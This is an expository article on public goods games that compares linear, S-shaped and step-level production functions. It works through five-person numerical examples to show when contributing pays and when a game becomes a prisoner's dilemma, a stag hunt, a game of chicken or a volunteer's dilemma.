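# Linear and Step-Level Public Goods Games and the Incentive to Contribute

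## What is a public goods game, and what is a production function?

A public goods game models a common situation in which each member of a group decides separately how much to contribute to something that every member will enjoy, whether or not they contributed. Economists, psychologists and political scientists use it to study why groups fail to get things that all their members want, and biologists use it to study how cooperation evolves. Every such game has a production function, which is the rule that turns total contributions into an amount of the good. The function can be a straight line, a curve or a step, and its shape changes how much a self-interested member should contribute.

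### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that everyone in a group can enjoy once it exists, whether or not they helped to provide it. Wikipedia is an example. Anyone can read it for free, and according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* (2026), it runs no advertisements and relies on donations and on editors who are largely volunteers. A reader who has never given a dollar or corrected a typo sees the same articles as one who gives every year. Free riding means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. Economists use the term without implying blame.

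Many later writers adopted the definition of a public good that the economist Mancur Olson gave in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A good is public if, once one member of a group consumes it, "it cannot feasibly be withheld from the others in that group". The same good can therefore be public for some people and private for others. A parade is public for those who live in tall buildings along the route and private for those who must buy a ticket to the stands. Olson wrote mostly about lobbies, labour unions and other organisations that serve a common interest, but he also tested his argument on the state. Defence, policing and the legal system protect practically everyone in a country, and he pointed out that no major state in modern history had supported itself on voluntary contributions, despite the force of patriotism.

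Many economists also require that one person's use leave just as much for everyone else, but Olson did not. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, contrasted a lighthouse, which serves any number of ships, with a pie that nobody can be kept from sharing but that shrinks with every slice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the reasoning behind free riding roughly as follows. If the others produce the good, a member gets it without paying, and if they don't, that member's payment won't bring it about, so either way the member does better to keep the money. When enough people reason like this, the group gets none of the good, or some members produce too little of it while the rest free ride. The second step is the weak point because it holds only if no single payment makes much difference, which depends on the production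 function.

### Four terms from game theory

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. For example, everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the left alone would risk a collision.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether the other confesses or stays silent. Both therefore confess. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but each suspect would have preferred that both stay silent, so an equilibrium need not be good for any player.

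In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting in their own interest, but if everyone does so, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Herders who share a pasture face this dilemma when each gains by adding another cow, but the grass runs out if they all do.

In a coordination game, players gain by fitting their choices together, but they may not know what the others will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who agree to meet at the cathedral, but one goes to St Patrick's and the other to St Brendan's. They miss each other because neither knew which cathedral the other meant, not because either wanted to cheat.

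### The linear game

A linear public good is one to which every contribution adds the same amount, whatever others give. In the usual laboratory version, each of N players receives an endowment of E tokens. Without seeing what the others do, each player puts some number c of those tokens into a common pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor a and divides the result equally among all N players, including any who put in nothing. Each player's payoff is then:

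payoff = E − c + (a/N) × total contributions

The fraction a/N is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR: what a contributor gets back from each token contributed.

Suppose a player moves one token from their own account to the pot. They lose the token and get back the MPCR, whatever the other players do, because the formula adds contributions together. If the MPCR is below 1, the move always loses money, so giving nothing is a dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which nobody gives. But the same token pays the MPCR to each of N players, so the group receives N times the MPCR. If the MPCR is above 1/N, that product is greater than 1, and everyone is better off if everyone gives than if nobody does. The linear game is therefore a social dilemma when the MPCR is between 1/N and 1. Above 1, a player profits from contributing even alone. Below 1/N, the pot returns less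 than the group puts in, so both the individual players and the group do better by keeping the tokens.

Suppose five people have 10 tokens each. For simplicity, each person either keeps all 10 or contributes all 10, and the good is worth 30 tokens to each member when all five contribute. If the good is linear, each contribution adds a fifth of that, 6 tokens, to everyone's payoff. A contributor gives up 10 tokens and gets back 6, so the MPCR is 0.6, well inside the range from 0.2 to 1.

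| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 22 |
| 3 | 24 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 | 34 |

In every row, a player earns 4 more tokens by keeping than by contributing. Yet the five players get 30 each if they all contribute and 10 each if none does. A lone free rider gets the most, 34, while the four contributors get 24 each.

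The same arithmetic applies to larger, more realistic cases. *A Theory of the Critical Mass* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) gives the hypothetical example of a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close. Closure would lower home values by an average of $20,000, and spending $100,000 on a lawyer would certainly keep the school open. Suppose the chance of saving the school rises linearly with the money raised. A $100 gift then raises that chance by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $20 to the giver, so the MPCR is 0.2 and the giver loses $80. Strictly self-interested owners would therefore give nothing, and their homes would lose $20 million in total value. But each gift is also worth $20 to each of the other 999 households, so if every household gave $100, each would end up $19,900 better off.

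The effect of group size on the incentive to contribute depends on whether members divide the good or each enjoy all of it. Olson argued that large groups fail because each member's share of the gain is so small. This is true of a good that is divided, like the pie, where going from five players to ten with the multiplication factor fixed at 3 cuts the MPCR from 0.6 to 0.3. But as Hovi notes, crediting a 1974 argument by Chamberlin, Olson's argument does not apply to a good like the lighthouse, which each user enjoys in full however many others there are. If the school district gained another thousand homes, a $100 gift would still return $20 to the giver, and its total value to the neighbourhood would double.

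### The shapes of production functions

In the linear game the production function is nothing more than multiplication by a constant. Real goods need not behave that way.

Some public goods are roughly linear. When waiters pool their tips and split them evenly, for example, each extra dollar that any of them brings in adds the same few cents to everyone's share.

A decelerating function has diminishing returns, so the early contributions produce most of the benefit. Oliver and colleagues gave the example of residents of a middle-class district calling city hall about a pothole. In their made-up but plausible figures, the first call raises the chance of a repair to 0.4, the second to 0.7 and the third to 0.8, while the next three together raise it only to 0.9. By the sixth call, the increment, meaning the extra benefit each member receives when one more person contributes, is close to zero.

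With an accelerating production function, early contributions add little to the public good and later ones add more. Their example is a community centre. Volunteers must buy land and materials and put up the building, but nobody can meet there until the last few hours of painting and furnishing are done.

An S-shaped function starts slowly, climbs steeply and then levels off. Oliver and colleagues say economists usually assume this shape, and they treat decelerating and accelerating curves as special cases of it. In their second pothole example, set in a poor district with little political influence, twenty calls bring the chance of a repair to 0.01, forty bring it to 0.1 and sixty bring it to 0.9. They present this as a case of acceleration, but further calls can add at most 0.1, so the curve must eventually level off.

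A public good with a single step is called a step-level public good. None of it is provided until contributions reach a certain total, called the threshold, and then all of it is. Majority voting works this way, because the one vote that turns a minority into a majority decides the outcome. Other writers call these threshold, lumpy or discrete goods, and call the threshold a provision point.

A good can also have several steps. Hovi lists roads, rails and bridges among the things people can build only in massive lumps. A railway that opens one station at a time has a step at each station.

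The five-person example can take any of these shapes. Here is what the good might be worth to each member, in tokens, before subtracting anyone's costs:

| Number who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Decelerating | 0 | 12 | 20 | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Accelerating | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| S-shaped | 0 | 2 | 8 | 22 | 28 | 30 |
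| Single step, at three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Two steps, at two and four | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |

Every row begins at 0 and ends at 30, so the choice between "nobody gives" and "everybody gives" is the same in all six. The rows differ in steepness, meaning how much of the total benefit comes from a few increments. The third contributor adds 6 tokens to each member's benefit in the linear case, 14 in the S-shaped case and the full 30 in the single-step case. A contribution costs 10 tokens in every row, and a self-interested player has to compare that cost with the amount it adds to their own benefit.

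*The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993) treats the overall production function as a composite of three relations: between the costs people bear and the resources they contribute, between those resources and the level of the good, and between the level of the good and the value people experience. If neighbours chip in for fuel to heat a shared hall, for example, the fuel may produce warmth at a steady rate, while comfort rises quickly over the first few degrees and hardly at all over the last few. The overall curve then decelerates, even though the heating itself is linear. In the school example the good is all or nothing, but the production function can still be smooth, because the residents' money raises the probability of getting the school.

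For a similar reason, Hovi regards lumpiness as a matter of degree. National defence seems like a good that a country can buy in any quantity, but it is lumpy if spending below some level deters nobody. In the experiment reported in *Mapping the Production and Mobilization Functions of Collective Action*, most of the typical patterns in people's estimates were decelerating, meaning that they expected diminishing returns, and a minority were linear or roughly constant.

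### How the straight line became the standard case

Olson's core argument was that in a large organisation, the loss of one dues payer does not noticeably increase the burden on any other, so a rational member will not expect their own withdrawal to drive others out. He was describing a good with many tiny increments and no step that anyone could hope to trigger, though he did not write down a linear production function. He concluded that self-interested people will not contribute unless the group is quite small or something compels them. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, this conclusion soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

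In the late 1970s the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave high-school students tokens that they could invest privately or in a group exchange. The payoffs in their first study were far from linear. In the version for groups of 80, the group's earnings jumped from $54 to $320 once investment reached 8,000 tokens. Marwell and Ames removed the jump in a follow-up study. In 1984 the economists Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas ran a cleaner linear design, with students at computer terminals in groups of four or ten, one cent for every token kept, and an MPCR of either 0.3 or 0.75. They also introduced the term MPCR. The linear design is useful to experimenters because one number summarizes the incentive to contribute, and because theory predicts contributions of exactly zero, so any contribution must come from confusion or some motive other than money.

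The objection that many goods are lumpy gained support in the early 1980s, but the idea is much older. In the eighteenth century David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand neighbours cannot. In 1982 Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward argued that lumpy goods, including many environmental ones, often do not produce a prisoner's dilemma. Palfrey and Rosenthal, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, worked out the equilibria of a game in which the good is provided only if enough people each make a fixed contribution. In 1985 Oliver and colleagues complained that many nontechnical discussions still assumed a linear production function, and warned that this assumption leads to "rather extreme consequences".

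As recently as 2024, *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* described an "overwhelming focus" on linear goods in both evolutionary theory and behavioural experiments, with thresholds as the notable exception. In *Continuous versus Step-Level Public Good Games*, Abele and Stasser (2005), who call the linear game "continuous", found that many studies in social psychology had used thresholds, but that reviews often did not record which studies had done so. A reader of such a review cannot tell whether a given result comes from a game in which giving nothing is always the best reply.

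## When does the shape of returns make contributing pay?

Contributing pays for a self-interested player when their contribution raises their own benefit by more than it costs them. Let f(j) be what the good is worth to each member when j people contribute, and let c be the cost of contributing. If m others contribute, a player who joins them gets f(m+1) and pays c, while a player who stays out gets f(m) and pays nothing. Contributing is therefore better exactly when:

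f(m+1) − f(m) > c

The left-hand side is the increase in the player's return from their own contribution, so the good's total value does not appear in the condition. A player has no reason to contribute 10 tokens to a good worth 30 to them if they will get the 30 anyway, or if they will get nothing even after contributing.

### Finding the equilibria

In *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) call the increment minus the cost the "gain from switching". Knowing this gain for each possible number of other contributors is enough to find every equilibrium in which players do not randomise.

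In the five-person example, where contributing costs 10 tokens, suppose the successive increments are 3, 4, 16, 4 and 3. The gains from switching are then −7, −6, +6, −6 and −7. Nobody contributing is an equilibrium because a lone contributor would lose 7 tokens. Three people contributing is also an equilibrium, because each of the three would lose 6 tokens by quitting and each of the other two would lose 6 by joining. No other number of contributors is an equilibrium, because each contributor would gain by quitting.

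Peña and colleagues point out that when the cost is at least as large as the largest increment, contributing never brings a positive gain, so keeping is always the best choice. When the cost is no larger than the smallest increment, contributing is always best. The shape therefore affects a self-interested player's choice only when some increments are above the cost and others are below it.

For contributing to pay at any point, the function must be steeper there than a straight line with the same total benefit, by a factor of more than 1 divided by the line's MPCR. In the example, the total benefit is 30 and the average increment is 6, so the line's MPCR is 0.6. One person's contribution must therefore add more than 10, which is a third of the total and 1.67 times the average. In the example of the threatened school, the MPCR was 0.2, so some stretch of the curve would have to be more than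 five times as steep as the line. Suppose the chance of saving the school stayed at zero until the neighbours had raised $45,000, then climbed steadily to certainty at $55,000. Each $100 gift in that range would raise the chance by one percentage point, which is worth $200 to the giver instead of the $20 the gift would return on the straight line, so a self-interested homeowner would make it. But the first 450 gifts would add nothing, so nobody would want to go first.

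### Five shapes compared

The table applies the rule to five production functions for the five-person example. All of them yield 30 tokens per member when everyone contributes. The group's total is all the tokens the five players hold at the end, including those they kept.

| Shape | Increments | Equilibria (number contributing) | Group's total at the best equilibrium | Best number for the group | Group's total at that number |
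|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 150 |
| Gentle S | 4, 7, 8, 7, 4 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 150 |
| Steep S | 3, 4, 16, 4, 3 | 0, 3 | 135 | 5 | 150 |
| Two steps | 0, 15, 0, 15, 0 | 0, 2, 4 | 160 | 4 | 160 |
| One step | 0, 0, 30, 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 170 | 3 | 170 |

A self-interested player has no more reason to contribute when returns follow the gentle S-shaped curve than when they are linear. Even the third contributor, who adds the most, gets back 8 tokens for the 10 they put in.

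Under the steep S, it is an equilibrium for three of the five players to contribute. Each contributor ends with 23 tokens and would end with 17 by quitting. Each free rider ends with 33 and would end with 27 by contributing. But the group would do best if all five contributed. A fourth contribution, for example, would cost 10 tokens and return 20 across the group.

With two steps, a group with two contributors is stuck in a different way. One more contributor would add nothing, but two more would raise the group's total from 105 to 160. With one step, a fourth contributor would add nothing, so three are enough. Those three get 30 each and the two free riders get 40 each. The risk is that the players end up at the other equilibrium, where nobody contributes and each gets 10.

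The steep S and the single step have the same pattern of positive and negative gains, and therefore the same equilibria. In 2010 Susanne Abele, Garold Stasser and Christopher Chartier described a step-level problem as one in which contributions have no effect except at a specific level of cooperation. Every contribution to the steep S has some effect, yet a self-interested player would treat it much like a step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside tipping points and steps before it gives the standard argument for free riding, and keeps the goods that generally increase with contributions. The steep S is one of these goods, but it still gives the third contributor a reason to contribute. The argument needs the stronger condition that no increment exceeds the cost. The entry comes close to assuming this when it supposes a very large group, in which a member's share of what they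 add may be vanishingly small.

The same rule applies to curves that bend only one way. If the increments are 12, 8, 5, 3 and 2, only the first contributor gains by contributing, so the only equilibrium has one contributor, although the group would do best with four or five. If they are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, in equilibrium either nobody contributes or everybody does. When all five contribute, anyone who stops drops from 30 tokens to 28.

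The cost of contributing can also depend on how many people contribute. Peña and colleagues allow for this, and in several of the biological models they review, contributors split a fixed cost. Suppose the five players face the linear returns but split a cost of 10 tokens. A lone contributor pays 10 for a return of 6, but two contributors pay 5 each, and the share falls further with each additional contributor. Everyone contributing is now an equilibrium, and so is nobody contributing, even though the returns are linear.

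Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) plots the payoff from each of two choices against the number of other people who choose cooperatively. If the two curves never cross, one choice is dominant. For the line in the five-person example, the curves are parallel and 4 tokens apart. For the steep S, they cross twice, once on each side of the point where two others contribute.

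Schelling also drew attention to the smallest group whose members would gain by all cooperating even if everyone else free rode. In the linear game, that group is two people, who would each get 12 tokens instead of 10. They would need an enforceable contract, because each could gain 4 tokens by breaking it. In the single-step game, the group is three people, who need no contract because anyone who stopped contributing would lose 20 tokens.

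### Dilemma or coordination problem?

Researchers often assume that in a public goods game the individual's interest always conflicts with the group's, and that an individual always does better by keeping their tokens. Abele and Stasser argued in 2005 that neither assumption holds when the game has a threshold. In their example, three people have four tokens each and the threshold is nine. Under one of their payoff rules, each token kept is worth 3, a pot of fewer than nine tokens is worth nothing, and a pot of nine or more is multiplied by 6 and divided equally.

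Suppose a player knew that the other two had put in a total of five tokens. Putting in all four of their own would bring the pot to the threshold of nine and earn the player 18, while keeping all four would earn 12, so the best reply is to give everything. If the others had put in six, seven or eight tokens, the best reply would be to give three, two or one. If they had put in four or fewer, the player couldn't reach the threshold and should give nothing. No choice is best in every case, so there is no dominant strategy.

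The example also shows how the increment rule changes when players can give part of their endowment. A player then compares the cost of giving any number of tokens with what those tokens would jointly add. The first three of the player's four tokens would add nothing on their own, but all four together are worth giving.

In *Continuous and step-level pay-off functions in public good games*, Abele and Stasser (2007) concluded that a continuous game is a social dilemma, whereas a step-level game is "primarily a social coordination game". They inferred that researchers cannot safely generalise results from step-level games to continuous ones. Sollars (2003) reports that the philosopher Jean Hampton had also argued that a good produced in a single step presents its beneficiaries with a coordination game.

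The increment rule makes the difference exact if one also asks when a contribution is good for the group. A contribution to a group of N people costs c and produces N times the increment, so the group gains when the increment is above c/N. In the five-person example c/N is 2. This gives three ranges:

- Below 2 tokens, a contribution is a loss for the contributor and for the group.
- Between 2 and 10 tokens, it is a gain for the group and a loss for the contributor.
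- Above 10 tokens, it is a gain for both.

Only increments in the middle range create a social dilemma. All the increments of the line and the gentle S are in this range. The single step has increments of 0 and 30, which are both outside it, so if a player knew what the others were doing, the choice that was best for that player would always be best for the group too. The same is true of the two steps of 15. The steep S has four increments in the middle range and one above it.

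Some conflict of interest remains even with a single step, because every member would rather free ride than be one of the necessary contributors. In the 2005 paper, Abele and Stasser described behaviour in threshold games as a mix of cooperation and coordination. Their three-person example has an obvious fair solution, in which each player gives three tokens. The five-person example has none if the threshold is three contributors and each player must give all or nothing, because any of ten trios could provide the good and each would leave two people free riding.

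### Cutting a line into steps

Abele and Stasser (2007) observed that a designer can blur the distinction between linear and step-level games by cutting a continuous function into steps or by adding steps to a single-step game. They also set out to identify which features of a payoff function mark the transition from a dilemma to a coordination problem. By the increment rule, a coordination problem begins to appear when an increment rises above the cost of contributing, c, and a dilemma begins to appear when an increment falls between c/N and c.

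Suppose the 30-token benefit is divided into equal steps and each player contributes either 10 tokens or nothing. A decisive contribution, meaning one that completes a step, pays if there is one step worth 30 or two worth 15 each. With three steps worth 10 each, a decisive contributor only breaks even. With four steps worth 7.5 each, a decisive contributor loses 2.5 tokens, even though the good still arrives in jumps. Five steps worth 6 each give the linear game. In general, a decisive contribution pays only if the number of equal steps is less than the total benefit divided by the cost of contributing.

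In a larger group, the steps can be much finer before the dilemma returns. If 100 people each contribute 10 tokens or nothing, and the good is worth 300 tokens to each of them when all contribute, the MPCR of the line is 0.3. Suppose the line is divided into 20 steps, each requiring five contributions and worth 15 tokens to each person. This staircase would look nearly straight on a graph, but someone whose contribution completes a step still gains 5 tokens, and the game has 21 equilibria, one at each multiple of five contributors from 0 to 100. With 50 steps worth 6 tokens each, completing a step returns less than the 10 tokens contributed, so the only equilibrium has no contributors.

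If players can give any whole number of tokens, the dilemma comes back gradually. In the five-person example, equal steps reach the full benefit once the players have given all 50 tokens.

| Number of equal steps | Tokens to complete one step | Value of one step to each member | Largest total in any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 30 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
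| 25 | 2 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

With ten steps, each player can give 3 tokens in equilibrium. Withdrawing them would save 3 and lose a step worth 3, so no one has a reason to change. No equilibrium has a larger total, because someone would then be giving at least 4 tokens and could save 4 by giving up a step worth only 3. With five or more steps, the players complete at most three in equilibrium, and three steps add up to less as the steps shrink. In every row, the group would still do best by contributing all 50 tokens.

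Adding a step to a single-step game can open a gap between the equilibrium and the group's best outcome. Chewning, Coller and Laury (2001), in *Voluntary contributions to a multiple threshold public good*, designed an experiment around this effect. They first added a second provision point, which lowered the equilibrium contribution without changing the efficient contribution. They then added a third, higher provision point, which raised the efficient contribution without changing the equilibria.

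The five-person example can reproduce both changes. A single step at four contributors, worth 30 tokens, has equilibria at zero and four. If reaching two contributors instead produces 22 of those tokens and reaching four produces the other 8, the equilibria become zero and two, because nobody will pay 10 tokens to complete a step worth 8. Four contributors is still best for the group. If a fifth contributor adds another 5 tokens, the best number for the group rises to five, but the equilibria stay at zero and two.

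Adding a step can also remove an equilibrium below it. In *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies*, the step-level game has two players with 10 tokens each. If they contribute fewer than 12 in total, they lose what they gave. At 12 each receives 10, and at 16 each receives 15. The study counts 12 as a coordinated outcome because no tokens are wasted, but by the increment rule it is not an equilibrium. If both players give 6, each ends up with 14, but either could give 10 instead, raising the total to 16, and end up with 15. The same holds for any split of the 12 tokens, because at least one player has given 6 or fewer and can add four tokens to get five back. The only equilibrium totals are therefore 0 and 16. By contrast, in *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods*, another two-player experiment, no standard Nash equilibrium reaches the second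 step.

A group can also create a step where none exists naturally. Myatt and Wallace (2005), in *Production Targets and Free Disposal in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, give the example of a committee whose quorum rule discards any decision made by too few members. When attendance exactly meets the quorum, every member present is decisive. If the five players with the linear good agreed to throw away all output unless everyone contributed, the increments would change from 6 each to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 30. Everyone contributing would then be an equilibrium in which no output is thrown away.

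It is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. Myatt and Wallace show that this holds whenever no member would pay for the whole target alone. They also doubt that a group will reach a very ambitious target. In a simple version of their model, they compare the two equilibria by risk dominance, which favours the choice that does better when a player has no idea what the others will do. Contributing meets this criterion only if the good is worth at least as much to one member as the combined costs of all the contributors. In the five-person example, the good is worth 30 to each member and the combined cost is 50, so contributing does not meet it.

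### The tilted S

In 2005, Abele and Stasser proposed replacing the step with a "tilted S" rather than a straight line. This curve rises at every point but fastest in the middle. Their example is a local library that needs a certain amount of money to maintain the building, clean the shelves and stock some recent books. With less, it would survive, but somewhere shabbier and with fewer new books. Once the library is in good order, further donations still help, but adding an espresso bar does little for its basic services. They suggested that at every point on such a curve, an individual can be better off not contributing, even though the group would be worse off if everyone refused. The conflict between individual and group interests would vary in strength but never disappear.

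Given the three ranges, a tilted S keeps the conflict at every point only if all its increments lie between c/N and c, or between 2 and 10 tokens in the five-person example. The gentle S meets this condition. Successive contributors lose 6, 3, 2, 3 and 6 tokens by contributing, while the group gains 10, 25, 30, 25 and 10. The steep S fails it because the third contributor profits from contributing.

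An S shape is therefore not enough. Abele and Stasser recognised this in a footnote about an early experiment by Marwell and Ames, in which the group's earnings rose sharply. They noted that the design resembled their own proposal but included a region where contributing was better for the individual.

The test also limits how much the curve can bend, leaving room for a pronounced S only at intermediate MPCRs. If a straight line would have an MPCR of 0.9, the average increment is 9 tokens and the steepest can be at most 10, so the S would be hard to tell from a line. If the MPCR is just above 0.2, no increment can fall far below the average without wasting the group's tokens.

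Strictly self-interested players contribute nothing on a tilted S that passes the test, just as they contribute nothing on the line. The shape does matter to people who care about the other players. On the line, each contributor gives up a net 4 tokens, and the other four players gain 24 in total. On the gentle S, the first contributor gives up a net 6 tokens and the others gain 16, while the third gives up only 2 and the others gain 32.

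Suppose each player values another player's token at a tenth of one of their own. An increment is then worth 1.4 times its size to the person who produces it. On the line, that is 8.4 tokens, still less than the cost of 10, so nobody contributes. On the gentle S, the third contribution is worth 11.2 to the contributor, while the second and fourth are worth 9.8. The game now has one equilibrium with no contributors and another with three, as the single-step game does. Abele and Stasser wanted a game that psychologists could use to study cooperation without a coordination problem. The tilted S is such a game if the players are selfish, but a little concern for others can bring the coordination problem back.

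## Is a step-level good a prisoner's dilemma, a game of chicken or a coordination game?

A good that arrives in one step can produce a game of chicken or a coordination game, depending mainly on how many contributors it needs. If every contributor pays the same fixed amount, such a good cannot produce a prisoner's dilemma, where keeping one's money is dominant but everyone would gain if all contributed.

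Suppose the step is worth r to each member and contributing costs c. When r is no larger than c, keeping is always best, but nobody would gain if all contributed. When r is larger than c, everyone gains if all contribute, but a member whose contribution completes the step also gains by making it. Neither case is a prisoner's dilemma, but several smaller steps can create one, as the four steps worth 7.5 tokens each did.

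### One contributor, three or five

Let k be the threshold, the number of contributors the good needs. In the five-person example, the good is now worth 30 tokens to each member once k people contribute. A player's payoff depends on how many of the other four contribute:

| Others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, contribute | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| k = 1, keep | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
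| k = 3, contribute | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| k = 3, keep | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| k = 5, contribute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| k = 5, keep | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Game theorists call the game with k = 1 the volunteer's dilemma. Hovi illustrates it with several people standing on a dock when someone is about to drown. One of them has to jump in, and a second rescuer would get wet without helping. If nobody contributes, any of the five could raise their payoff from 10 to 30 by contributing, so that is not an equilibrium. Two contributors are not an equilibrium either, because each could stop and get 40. That leaves five equilibria, each with a different person contributing while the other four free ride. A contributor is sure of 30 tokens, so the only reason to hesitate is that somebody else might contribute, but if all five hesitate, each gets 10.

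Hovi uses a committee example from Taylor and Ward for the case where the good requires more than one contributor but not all of them. Two members will certainly attend and vote against a proposal. Five others support it, but each would rather stay at home. The proposal passes if three supporters attend, so there are ten equilibria in which it passes, one for each trio of supporters. There is also one in which no supporter attends. When the proposal passes, the two supporters who stay at home free ride.

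A supporter now has two reasons to stay home. If fewer than two others attend, the proposal fails and the trip is wasted. If three or more others attend, the proposal would have passed anyway. Hovi expects groups to fail more often here than in the volunteer's dilemma, because no member can secure the good alone. Some authors use "volunteer's dilemma" for all threshold games, which obscures this difference.

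With k = 5, everyone must contribute. Hovi's example, taken from Russell Hardin, is quiet on a suburban Sunday, which one neighbour with a lawn mower can destroy. In one equilibrium everybody contributes, and in the other nobody does. Nobody can free ride, because a neighbour who mows loses the quiet too, so each neighbour's only fear is that someone else will start mowing.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player would contribute if assured that the others would. They also call it a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, gives the condition for hunting stag in the two-player game: the chance that the other hunter cooperates must exceed (r − q)/(s − q), where a shared stag is worth s, a rabbit r and a failed stag hunt q. In the five-person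 example, the chance that all four others contribute must exceed (10 − 0)/(30 − 0), or one third. If each of them is 70% likely to contribute, independently of the rest, that chance is only 24%, so keeping is the better choice.

Gold argues that rational people will not necessarily reach the outcome in which all contribute, even though everyone prefers it. Standard game theory tells players to choose what is best given their beliefs about the others, but it gives them no reason to believe that the others will hunt stag. An expectation that everyone will hunt rabbit is just as self-fulfilling.

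Gold considers a possible solution called team reasoning, in which players ask "What should we do?", work out which combination of actions is best for the group, and then each do their part. With k = 5, there is one such combination, so every supporter knows what to do. With k = 3, all ten trios give the group the same total of 170 tokens. Supporters who use team reasoning can conclude that three of them should attend, but without a unique best combination, none of them can work out whether to go.

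### Chicken, and the advantage of committing first

In a game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to The Free Rider Problem* ranks holding course while the other swerves as each player's best outcome, followed by both swerving, swerving alone, and neither swerving. In the prisoner's dilemma the last two are reversed, so a player would rather see both defect than be the only one to cooperate.

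In a two-player example, each player has 10 tokens to keep or contribute, and the good is worth 18 tokens to each if both contribute. The value of the good when only one contributes determines which of the three games they are playing.

| Worth after one contribution | Lone contributor gets | Free rider gets | Each gets if both contribute | Each gets if neither does | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
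| 0 (step at two) | 0 | 10 | 18 | 10 | Stag hunt |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 10 | Assurance game |
| 9 (line) | 9 | 19 | 18 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 14 | 14 | 24 | 18 | 10 | Chicken |
| 18 (step at one) | 18 | 28 | 18 | 10 | Volunteer's dilemma |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma in the middle of the table, where one contribution produces between 8 and 10 of the 18 tokens. Below 8, a player does better by joining a contributor than by free riding. Above 10, a player does better by contributing alone than by letting the good fail. Heckathorn (1996) describes the move toward the top of the table, where a more sharply accelerating production function makes partial cooperation worth less and turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The two steps are the extreme cases of accelerating and diminishing returns.

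In *Chickens, Whales and Lumpy Goods* (1982), Taylor and Ward argued that chicken often describes the provision of lumpy goods better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In a game of chicken, a self-interested member may be able to force others to contribute by making their own contribution impossible before anyone contributes. Similarly, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins at chicken because the other driver then has to swerve.

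Suppose two of the five supporters on the committee book flights for the day of the vote. The proposal now needs all three remaining supporters, and each of them gains by attending if the other two do. The travellers get 40 tokens and the others get 30. But if a third supporter also books a flight, the proposal fails and everyone gets 10. The number who can profit from leaving is at most the number the group can spare, which is four when k = 1, two when k = 3 and none when k = 5. The race to commit is therefore like a game of chicken, since every supporter wants to be one of the two who leave, but all of them lose if three do. Taylor and Ward left open whether one member's commitment would encourage others to follow or put them off, and whether commitments would settle down in time.

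When k = 5, a binding promise to contribute is useful because it assures the others of one more contribution. When k = 1, whoever makes that promise volunteers to pay for everyone.

Hovi describes another, conditional kind of commitment. In the summer of 1986, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait declared that they would not help hold up the oil price unless other exporters did so. If the others believed this, even a small producer such as Norway could expect its refusal to bring down the whole arrangement. Hovi suggests that such threats can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, even though the price itself can rise or fall by any amount.

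### Hovi's classification

Hovi's article, published four years after Taylor and Ward's, sorts public goods by whether they are lumpy, whether one person's use leaves less for others, and whether the group is large or small. Hovi applies the prisoner's dilemma to a good that comes in any quantity and that a large group must divide, such as the extra profit many competing producers make by cutting output to raise the price. If there are only a few producers, each gets a large enough share that it may profit from cutting output even if the others don't, and the game becomes chicken.

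Hovi also holds that a continuous good which everyone can enjoy in full always leads to chicken, because each member would provide some of it if nobody else did. This claim is weak, because in the linear five-person example a lone contributor pays 10 tokens and gets back only 6, although the group as a whole receives 30. Hovi replies in a note that something counts as a good only if people consider themselves better off having it and paying for it. But a group may be better off paying together for something that no member would pay for alone, which is the usual reason public goods are considered a problem.

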